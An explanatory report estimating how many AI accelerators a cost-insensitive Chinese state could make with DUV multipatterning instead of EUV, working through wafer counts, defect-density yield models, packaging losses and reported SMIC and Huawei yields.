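# Can a state that ignores cost make enough AI chips without EUV lithography?

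## How chips are patterned, and what it means for a state to ignore cost

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints computer chip patterns with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Factories in Taiwan use it to make the world's leading AI chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Chinese factories instead use an older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which prints coarser patterns with 193 nm light. They can make advanced chips this way, but slowly, and they have to discard many of them. A company that relied on sales would have little reason to make AI chips like this in bulk, but a government that wanted them for strategic reasons might accept the slow production and waste. China's government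 is now trying this at scale.

### From wafer to accelerator

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. One machine lays a thin film on the wafer (deposition), and another coats the film with resist, a substance that changes when exposed to light. A lithography machine then shines a pattern onto the resist. With the usual kind of resist, the lit areas become soluble and wash off, and gases or chemical baths remove the film they covered (etching). At some stages, a machine also implants ions in the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, which helps form the transistors. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. According to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), the whole process involves thousands of steps and takes more than three months.

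The lithography machine, or scanner, is essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that holds the pattern at four times its final size, according to ASML, and the optics shrink the image onto the wafer, one small field at a time until the wafer is full. An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through the machine. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must align with the layers below it to within nanometres. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay.

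A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, described the parts of an AI accelerator, the finished package that a data centre buys. Logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them, and both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight memory stacks. The Ascend 950, the 2026 flagship of the Chinese company Huawei, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each.

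### What the short wavelength does

A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 stands for everything else about the process, and ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

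The best DUV machines are called immersion DUV because the light passes through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets ASML reach an NA of 1.35. At k1 = 0.25, the smallest feature is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 35.7 nm. In a row of evenly spaced lines, that feature is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, so a single immersion exposure cannot bring that distance below about 71 nm. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter, and the same formula gives a line spacing of about 20 nm. EUV light is hard to make and steer. ASML produces it by vaporising droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. Most materials absorb it, so the machine needs a vacuum and extremely smooth mirrors instead of the lenses in a DUV machine.

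The densest process now in production in China is N+3, from SMIC, the country's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs). Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and measured its finest wires at 32.5 nm apart. One EUV exposure could in principle print that spacing. The finest spacing one immersion exposure can print is more than twice that, so SMIC uses multipatterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures, or from one exposure followed by repeated rounds of coating and etching.

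This takes more work on every wafer. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, written while the industry was preparing its first EUV processes, estimated that using immersion machines alone would take up to twice as many exposures. Each extra exposure needs its own resist, etching and measurement, so the wafer spends longer in the factory and there are more chances for a speck of dust or a misplaced pattern to ruin a die. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* lists the smaller build-up of overlay error among EUV's main advantages. China has a further handicap because since 2023 ASML has also been unable to sell it the most precise DUV scanners. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives an overlay of under 1 nm for the newest model and 1.6 nm for one that China may buy, with Chinese-built machines well behind both.

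The rejects lower the yield, the share of dies that work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% for SMIC's 7nm process, against 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. ("7nm" and "5nm" are names for process generations, not the length of anything on the chip.) Still, the method works. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. But N6 is an old process, and the one used for Nvidia's newest chips is about twice as dense.

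### What money can and cannot buy

A cost-insensitive producer keeps making something at a loss because its owner, usually a state, wants the output for its own sake. This is a matter of degree, and SMIC has acted both commercially and under state direction. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to AI dies, because phone processors are smaller and made better business sense. By June 2026, however, Ahmad and Wagner were reporting that SMIC was licensing its two best processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on the government's orders.

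A subsidy can pay for wafers that mostly end up as scrap, and for scanners that need several passes where an EUV machine would need one. It can also keep a factory half idle in case the state needs it. This may greatly expand what is technically possible. Patel and colleagues judge that an older ASML immersion scanner, which ASML may still sell to China, is perfectly capable of making 7nm-class chips and probably finer ones, if someone ignores or subsidises the lost throughput and yield.

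A government can't buy an EUV machine at any price if the seller is barred from selling it. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* cites an analyst whose assessment suggests that China is a long way from building its own. It is less clear whether China can buy parts for foreign machines. Washington has proposed controls on the subsystems inside chipmaking tools, but some suppliers are in countries, such as Switzerland, that have no such controls. Money can buy some expertise, and CXMT, China's main memory maker, hired engineers away from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It is harder to speed up development, because engineers improve a process by studying finished wafers, and a wafer takes months to make. Blablová and Rahman expect each of China's bottlenecks to need years of work even with massive subsidies.

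The line between the two categories shifts as export rules change. Japanese and Dutch controls have often come six months after the American ones or not at all, and Chinese firms have used the gap to rush in years' worth of equipment at a premium.

Waste also uses up scanner time, since a wafer that ends as scrap takes as many scanner hours as a good one. A state can make up for a poor yield by spending more only as long as it can get more scanners. After that, a poor yield means fewer chips, however much the state is willing to spend.

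### From machine hours to accelerators

For this reason an estimate of what such a state could produce has to start from machines and leave prices for later:

finished accelerators per year = machine hours × passes per hour ÷ passes per wafer × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Machine hours are the total hours that all the scanners run in a year. The first three terms give wafers per year. The industry usually states this as wafer starts per month (wspm), the number of wafers a factory begins processing each month. The remaining terms convert wafers into working dies and dies into packages. Yield has to account for packages that fail in assembly as well as dies that fail on the wafer.

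Memory, factory space and electric power then cap the result. These limits don't multiply like the terms of the formula. Instead, the tightest one sets the total, and any dies made beyond it are stockpiled. According to figures from Patel and colleagues, China was already short of memory in 2025, when it could make more Ascend dies than it had HBM for. The formula also holds only if lithography is the slowest stage in the factory. Multipatterning needs a lot of etching, so a factory could run short of etching machines and produce less than the formula predicts.

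Because the terms multiply, handicaps compound. Suppose two factories have the same scanners, but one needs twice as many passes per wafer and gets 45% of its dies to work, while the other gets 90%. The less efficient factory will finish a quarter as many accelerators. Its owner can make up the difference with four times the machine hours, if they are available. Errors compound too, so an estimate that doubles the true value of each of three terms gives a result eight times the true value.

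### Three meanings of "viable"

How many accelerators are enough depends on what the state wants them for. The least demanding aim is a supply for government and military use that no foreign country can cut off. Ahmad and Wagner similarly write that Chinese chips could matter strategically without matching TSMC, if they become good enough for security-sensitive work and for inference, the running of models already trained.

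A state might instead want enough chips for one frontier-scale cluster, an installation large enough to train a leading model. Analysts compare such totals in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of chips with the same peak arithmetic rate if all were Nvidia H100s, which began shipping in 2022. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, put the largest data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at about 275,000 H200s, which match the H100's arithmetic rate but have faster memory. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, about three times Colossus's total. But part of that output depends on foreign memory, many Chinese AI developers share the supply, and American companies were already building larger sites when McGuire wrote.

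The most demanding aim is a yearly output comparable to America's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, which would put Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's.

Much of the published scepticism is about whether the chips can make money, rather than whether enough of them can be made. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Zeiss does not think multipatterning with low yields can last commercially. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, so it has an interest in the answer. The experts quoted in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also consider further advances unlikely to be economically viable. They may all be right, but a government that ignores cost could carry on anyway. Their objections apply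 to such a government only where the losses come from something that money cannot fix.

### Where analysts disagree

Patel and colleagues argue that wafer capacity no longer limits production. They put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts per month for the end of 2025 and 80,000 for 2027, more than the HBM supply can support. A year later, Epoch AI also identified memory as the bottleneck for 2026. But the wafer count is in dispute. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report whose sources put China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers (presumably per month, the usual unit) in early 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. If the lower figure is right, the surplus of logic dies is much smaller than Patel and colleagues suppose, and may not exist.

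Others doubt that SMIC can make large AI dies well. According to TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), N+3 is good enough for a phone processor but will yield poorly on data-centre dies, which are much larger and so more likely to contain a defect. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) described how smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei had already shrunk its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the previous Ascend to about 400 mm² in the 950. According to Epoch AI, the 950 is made on N+3 and its first version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. SMIC can therefore make the dies, but we can't infer from this how many it scraps for each good one, because a buyer indifferent to cost would keep ordering at yields that no commercial customer would accept.

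McGuire expects the gap with America to persist almost no matter how much China spends. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies' own roadmaps imply they will be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by then, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's yearly compute. McGuire was arguing for keeping American export controls, but Epoch AI also estimates, from memory supply, that Huawei will stay far behind until at least 2030. Both compare China with Nvidia's entire output, and a state that wanted one large cluster, or a reliable supply for its army, would need only a small fraction of that.

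## Setting a compute target and converting it into wafers

Whether China can make enough chips depends on the target, which has to be chosen first. It could be a single large cluster, a steady national supply or parity with Nvidia, and these differ in size by a factor of almost 300. Converting the target into wafers takes only a short calculation, but it is easy to get wrong by a factor of two or more.

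### Three targets

For the single cluster, a reported plan by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, gives a useful sense of size. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which credits Bloomberg, puts the plan at 160,000 or more Ascend 950DTs, the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with faster memory. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and currently has no plan to train models on them. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and accounts of Bloomberg's reporting differ, though the outlets may be drawing on different Bloomberg stories. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, nobody has disclosed the size of the order or the chip model, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. The figure can still serve as a measure of size even if the chips never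 arrive.

One million H100e a year is a convenient round target for a national supply, slightly above what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. A country that made that many entirely from its own parts would be doing better than China is now, because Huawei still relies partly on foreign memory.

To match Nvidia, a state would need to make 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e) a year. Epoch AI derives this figure from an estimated 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026, mostly from the Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations. Chip counts alone are a poor guide because Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips are about a quarter of Nvidia's total but would provide far less than a quarter of the computing power.

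### From accelerators to wafers

AI chips do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak 8-bit rate by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950 reaches 1,000 trillion, or about half an H100, so one million H100e takes about two million Ascend 950s.

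Each Ascend 950 package holds two compute dies, so two million packages require four million dies. Counting packages instead of dies would halve the estimate, and industry labels make this mistake easy. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer:

dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

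Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. Some dies at the edge are incomplete because rectangular dies don't fit exactly on a round wafer. The second term, which is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, subtracts them. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die, the result is 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 complete dies.

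The true number of dies per wafer is probably a little lower, because the formula ignores the strips that the saw removes and the unusable rim of the wafer. A 3 mm rim would reduce the count to 137. An error in the die size could matter more. Epoch AI gives only a rounded 400 mm², and if the dies were 10% larger, 129 would fit on a wafer.

With 143 dies per wafer and half an H100 per package, the three targets come out as follows.

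| Target | H100e | Accelerators | Compute dies | Wafers at perfect yield | Wafers per month, spread over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported cluster | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 | 2,240 | 190 |
| One million H100e a year | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 28,000 | 2,300 |
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 23 million | 46 million | 92 million | 643,000 | 54,000 |

The table assumes perfect yield, meaning that every die works and every package survives assembly, so real factories need more wafers than it shows. It also leaves out the other chips in a cluster, such as processors and network switches, and any dies in the package that only handle input and output.

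If every die worked, SMIC could start enough wafers for DeepSeek's whole cluster in three and a half days, even at 20,000 wafers a month, roughly the lower estimate of China's capacity for 7nm-class and finer chips. Yet Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push*, again relaying a news agency's report, says the order could take more than a year to fill. Shortages of parts such as advanced memory could limit Huawei to the low hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026, and other customers also want those chips. The cluster would also be small by American standards, with less than a third of the arithmetic rate of xAI's Colossus at the end of 2025. Matching Colossus would take about 7,700 wafers if every die worked.

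The million-H100e target is also modest in wafers. If only one die in five worked, it would need fewer than 12,000 wafers a month.

Matching Nvidia's output would take 54,000 wafers a month before any losses, which is more than even the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025, 45,000. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 3nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 133,000 a month. A Chinese producer would also have to assemble 46 million packages a year, about 30 times Huawei's expected output in 2026, and find memory for all of them.

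### A gigawatt of Nvidia chips

American companies often state their plans in gigawatts of data-centre power. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel estimated that one gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks. Patel runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and co-wrote *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

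Patel then calculates how many EUV machines the wafers require. A 3nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which about 20 use EUV. The 3nm wafers therefore need 1.1 million EUV passes, and the 5nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. An EUV machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. Three and a half machines can therefore pattern a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year. They cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt itself.

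*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, allows a rough check of Patel's estimate. It estimates that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips if it moved a quarter of its smartphone wafers on N3, its 3nm process, to AI. That quarter is about 109,000 wafers, so each wafer yields about 6.4 Rubins. At the same rate, Patel's 55,000 wafers would yield about 350,000 Rubins, or 2.9 kilowatts of data-centre power for each, which is plausible once cooling and networking are included. The two estimates are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same firm.

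However, 6.4 is far below what geometry allows. A Rubin package has two compute dies. Even if each die were the maximum size of about 850 mm², 60 would fit on a wafer, enough for 30 packages. Failed dies explain part of the difference. Other chips in Nvidia's systems may also explain part of it, because TSMC makes the systems' processors and network switches on N3 too. It isn't clear how much each contributes, but a wafer count based on geometry alone could be several times too low even for the world's best foundry.

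The Rubin and Ascend figures are therefore not directly comparable. Patel puts Rubin's 16-bit rate at about 5,000 trillion operations per second, roughly five times the H100's. A gigawatt of Rubin would then be about 1.8 million H100e, or 32 per 3nm wafer, compared with 36 for the perfect Ascend wafer in the table. SMIC's wafer appears better, even though TSMC's process is much denser, because the Ascend figure assumes no losses and leaves out every supporting chip.

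### How much advanced silicon AI uses

The AI industry long needed only a small share of the world's advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, AI chips from the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the output of advanced logic dies, which it defines as those from 3nm to 5nm processes. That is about 400,000 wafers out of a total supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million. The same four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining dies and memory on an interposer. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from revenue and estimated yields, so the 12% is approximate. But even with a sizeable error, it would be far below 90%, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion that packaging and memory were the main limits in 2025.

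That has since changed at TSMC. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and they considered N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints on the industry. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 12%, because they cover a single process and include processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. Still, all the main accelerator families were moving to N3 in 2026, and TSMC was giving AI customers priority over makers of consumer electronics.

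A government could impose the same priority. SMIC has used its best lines mostly for phone processors, so a state could get many more wafers for AI chips by making fewer phone processors, before building any new factories. It would then depend more heavily on memory and packaging, as the American designers did in 2025.

### What to measure

H100e is a convenient unit for converting compute into wafers, because a chip's arithmetic rate depends closely on how much compute silicon it has. But the result depends on the number format. The Ascend 950 reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, about the H100's peak with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia did not build the H100 for 4-bit arithmetic, so if every chip were rated by its fastest format, an Ascend 950 would count as a whole H100. That would halve the wafers needed for a million H100e. It would also raise the target for parity,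 because Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, would count as nearly seven H100s.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, is often a better measure for inference. A chip generating text has to read the model's weights repeatedly and may spend much of its time waiting for them. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, which is comparable to the H100. DeepSeek's cluster would equal roughly 160,000 H100s by this measure, twice as many as when measured by arithmetic. Huawei's other version, the 950PR, has the same compute dies but reads only 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which needs more arithmetic for each byte read. The same number of wafers can therefore produce clusters of very different value for inference, depending on the memory.

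China's position also looks less bad when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM in 2026, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times larger than Huawei's in arithmetic but 71 times larger in bandwidth.

Power draw is useful for planning power stations and buildings, but it is a poor measure of how much computing a site does. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, so two sites that draw the same power can do very different amounts of computing. The site where DeepSeek plans to install its Ascend chips is meant to reach about one gigawatt, with the first part operating in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web. Reaching a gigawatt would not mean that it does as much computing as a one-gigawatt Rubin site.

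The chip ratings above are peaks, and chips fall short of them in real work. One reason is that large models run on many chips at once, and data moves more slowly between chips than within them. Patel puts the speed at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. A cluster of many weak chips sends more of its data over the slower links. Patel compared Nvidia's Blackwell with its older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, when both were producing 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second from the same Chinese models. Blackwell was about 20 times faster, although its arithmetic rate is only two or three times higher and TSMC makes both on the same class of process. A million H100e of Ascends would probably do less work than a million H100e of Blackwells, and for some tasks much less.

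Software can matter as much. Epoch AI cites a test in which one inference program got nearly five times as many tokens as another from the same Nvidia rack. It considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, and reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascends even with Huawei's engineers on site. Shan and Patel (2026) are more positive in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, where they call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, perhaps by 2027. Their evidence is more recent, since they wrote after DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main software tools on September 30, 2026. But those tools show that DeepSeek can use the chips, not that the chips match Nvidia's efficiency.

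Shan and Patel also found that "Ascend 950" covers chips of several grades. Only some of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so it also sells weaker chips with fewer working cores or less memory. This lets Huawei use dies it would otherwise scrap, but it means that multiplying the number of chips by the advertised speed overstates their total computing power.

### Year-end capacity and yearly output

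Foundry capacity figures usually describe a single date, often the end of a year, so multiplying a monthly figure by twelve overstates what a growing factory made that year. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses. Multiplying the midpoint of the end-2025 range by twelve gives 840,000 wafers, but if capacity grew steadily through the year, the total was about 645,000.

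Production time adds to the error. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, and Epoch AI allows another ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and a sold accelerator. The chips a company sells in a calendar year therefore come mostly from wafers it started from August of the previous year through July.

Suppose a foundry held steady at 20,000 wafers a month until January and then grew evenly to 100,000 a month by December. This is roughly the fastest version of the expansion that Nikkei's sources describe as China's goal. December's rate equals 1.2 million wafers a year, almost twice what the foundry would need to match Nvidia's 2026 output at perfect yield. But the foundry would start only 720,000 wafers during the year, and the accelerators sold by the end of December would come from only about 400,000. Even at perfect yield, those accelerators would fall more than a third short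 of Nvidia's 2026 output.

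## Yield: how many working AI chips each wafer gives

SMIC would need about 28,000 wafers a year to make a million H100e if every Ascend 950 die worked, but most of them probably don't. Large dies fail more often than small ones, so a factory with good yields on phone processors can have poor yields on AI chips made with the same machines.

### Defects and die size

Suppose that circuit-killing defects fall at random over the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then catches A × D of them on average. To find the chance that it catches none, divide it into n tiny squares. Each square has a chance of about AD/n of holding a defect, so the chance that all are clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches

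Y = exp(−A × D)

Under the Poisson yield model, doubling a die's area squares the yield, so if 70% of dies of one size work, only 49% of dies twice as large will.

In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has a die area of 137 mm². That implies about 0.26 defects per cm² (−ln 0.70 / 1.37). At the same density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, compared with 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, and 35% of the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950.

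The 35% may be too high. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put SMIC's phone-chip yield at 50–70% (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*), so Epoch AI's assumption is at the top of that range. SMIC also makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2, an older process than the N+3 it uses for the Ascend 950, and the extra patterning in N+3 creates more chances for defects.

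On the other hand, the Poisson model is too pessimistic about large dies if defects come in clusters. Several defects may then land on one die, which can fail only once, and leave its neighbours clean. A common formula for this case is

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means tighter clusters. For the same average density, clustering always gives a higher yield. If engineers instead fit both formulas to the same phone-chip yield, the clustered one gives higher figures only for dies larger than the phone chip. The table uses α = 2, a moderate degree of clustering.

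| Die area | Phone chips at 70%, random defects | Phone chips at 70%, clustered | Phone chips at 50%, random defects | Phone chips at 50%, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 41% | 13% | 20% |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 22% | 2% | 9% |

Figures for TSMC's 7nm process around 2020 give a rough check on the Poisson model. According to CSIS, about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies had no defects, while over 90% of Apple's A12 phone processors worked. For the A100, Nvidia's 826 mm² data-centre chip of that year, the 41.5% implies about 0.11 defects per cm². At that density, the model predicts a 92% yield for the A12, which measured about 83 mm². The check is weak if the 41.5% itself came from a defect-density calculation. If the figures are right, TSMC had less than half the defect density that Epoch AI's example implies for SMIC.

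At a 35% yield, making a million H100e a year takes about 79,000 wafers, or 6,600 a month. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 152,000 wafers a month, about 50% more than the 100,000 that China reportedly hopes to reach. At a 13% yield, a million H100e a year would take almost 18,000 wafers a month, nearly all of China's advanced output by the lower estimate.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

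Huawei's 950 has two logic dies in each package, like the 910C, but the dies are much smaller. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950.

About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer. If 18% work, the wafer gives 14 good dies with a total area of about 9,400 mm². If the dies are 400 mm² instead, 35% work, and the wafer gives about 50 good dies with a total area of about 20,200 mm², more than twice as much. Smaller dies help more when defects are more common. At TSMC's 2020 defect density, switching to the smaller dies would have added only about 40% to the working area.

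A wafer of 950 dies also gives more computing power than a wafer of 910C dies. A 910C performs up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), or about 0.8 of an H100. A wafer of 910C dies would give less than 6 H100e, while a wafer of 950 dies would give almost 13, even though each 950 counts as only half an H100. But a million H100e would take two million 950s, compared with about 1.2 million 910Cs, and every package needs memory, assembly and a network connection.

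Huawei could use even smaller dies. At the same defect density, 200 mm² dies would yield 59%, and each wafer would give about 80% more working silicon than with 400 mm² dies. But each package would need four dies.

### Using dies that have defects

An AI die consists largely of identical cores, so a defect in one core need not ruin the die. The designer can include more cores than the product needs and switch off any that fail. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 cores, for example, and the main data-centre version uses 132.

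Spare cores can greatly raise the yield. Suppose identical cores fill 70% of a 400 mm² die, and each die has 1.04 defects on average, as in Epoch AI's example. About 35% of dies have no defect. Another 37% have exactly one, and 70% of those defects land in a core. One spare core therefore raises the yield from 35% to 61%, and a second raises it to about 70%. Further spares add little, because about 27% of dies have a defect in the other 30% of the area, where spare cores can't help.

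A manufacturer can also leave out the spares and sell dies with failed cores as a slower model. According to CSIS, few buyers wanted such chips from Huawei in early 2025, though Nvidia had no trouble selling its own. Shan and Patel found that by autumn 2026 Huawei was selling several grades of Ascend 950. A government could also order state data centres to take the slower chips. Mixing them with full-speed chips would make large training runs harder to manage, because the faster chips often have to wait for the slowest.

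A stated yield therefore means little without a definition of a working die. The same wafers could have a yield of 35% if only perfect dies count and 61% if dies with one dead core also count.

### Joining several dies in a package

Splitting a processor into chiplets, smaller dies that share a package, helps only if the factory tests each die before assembly. If 35% of dies work and the factory pairs them without testing them, only 12% of pairs will have two good dies. This is one reason stacking logic dies, as Huawei plans to do for later Ascends, is harder with large dies than with phone chips.

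Packaging causes further losses. About 75% of 910Cs survived it in early 2025, according to CSIS's industry sources, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. At 80%, a million H100e needs 99,000 wafers instead of 79,000, and matching Nvidia needs about 190,000 wafers a month.

Dividing a chip into more chiplets gives its package more chances to fail during assembly. A 910C package holds two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. If 75% of packages survived assembly and all ten parts were equally likely to attach successfully, each part would have about a 97% chance. Replacing the two logic dies with four smaller ones would reduce the package survival rate to about 71%. The extra dies from each wafer would more than make up for that, but a failed package usually also wastes its memory, which China has less of than logic dies.

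Chiplets also reduce performance. Data that would travel along short wires inside one large die must instead cross the interposer, which takes more time and energy, and the circuits for these links take up part of each die. Smaller dies have more edge for their area, which leaves more room for connections. Two square 400 mm² dies have 160 mm of edge in total, compared with 113 mm for one square 800 mm² die, although the links between the two dies take up some of the extra edge. A total in H100e does not account for these drawbacks of chiplets.

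### What people have reported about SMIC

SMIC and Huawei do not publish their yields. The available figures come from unnamed people or analysts' estimates, and many articles repeat the same few figures.

Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) repeats figures from Reuters. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a higher yield, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100* quotes that report, and DigiTimes adds that Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS's sources rejected the Financial Times figure in March. TechNode gives an estimate by an analyst at Mizuho Securities. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen and the consultant Sam Wang, who estimated yields for three Huawei chips. SemiWiki's *China's largest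 foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* is a forum copy of a forecast from the Korean press.

| Date | Chip or process | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | Reuters' sources, in Trivium China |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | Earlier reports, in Trivium China |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Close to 40% | Financial Times' sources, in Wccftech |
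| March 2025 | Ascend 910B dies | 20% fully working | Industry sources, in CSIS |
| May 2025 | Ascend 910C | About 30% | Mizuho's estimate, in TechNode |
| June 2025 | 7nm-class | 46% for a phone chip, 25% for a large AI chip | Wang's estimate, in Lapedus |
| June 2025 | 5nm-class | 36% for a phone chip, 15% for a large AI chip | Wang's estimate, in Lapedus |
| June 2025 | SMIC's "5.5nm" pilot line | Below 20% | TD Cowen's belief, in Lapedus |
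| Before production began | SMIC's 5nm | Around 30% | Korean press forecast, in SemiWiki |

Whether the yield is 20% or 40% matters commercially because the Financial Times report suggested that 40% was enough to be profitable, according to Fortune (2025). CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have also counted chips that work at reduced performance, which would explain the gap. This is plausible because if 20% of 665 mm² dies are perfect, and identical cores again fill 70% of the area, accepting dies with one dead core raises the yield to about 43%.

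The phone-chip yields also fit the lower figure better. If 20% of 665 mm² dies are perfect, the Poisson model predicts that 72% of phone chips are too, just above CSIS's range of 50–70%, and the clustered model predicts 64%, which is within it. If 40% were perfect, the models would predict 80% or more. This doesn't prove that 20% was right, because both CSIS figures come from unnamed sources and may share the same errors.

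Another 20% figure is similarly unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* describes a Korean report that four out of five 910Bs were defective. Depending on the translation, that could mean they were useless or only that they needed some cores switched off. The two figures in Trivium China are also odd, because a 910C contains two 910B dies. They would be consistent if Huawei joined dies without testing them first. A 50% die yield would give 25% good pairs, and an 80% packaging yield would reduce that to 20%. But no report describes such a process, and testing the dies first would make more sense.

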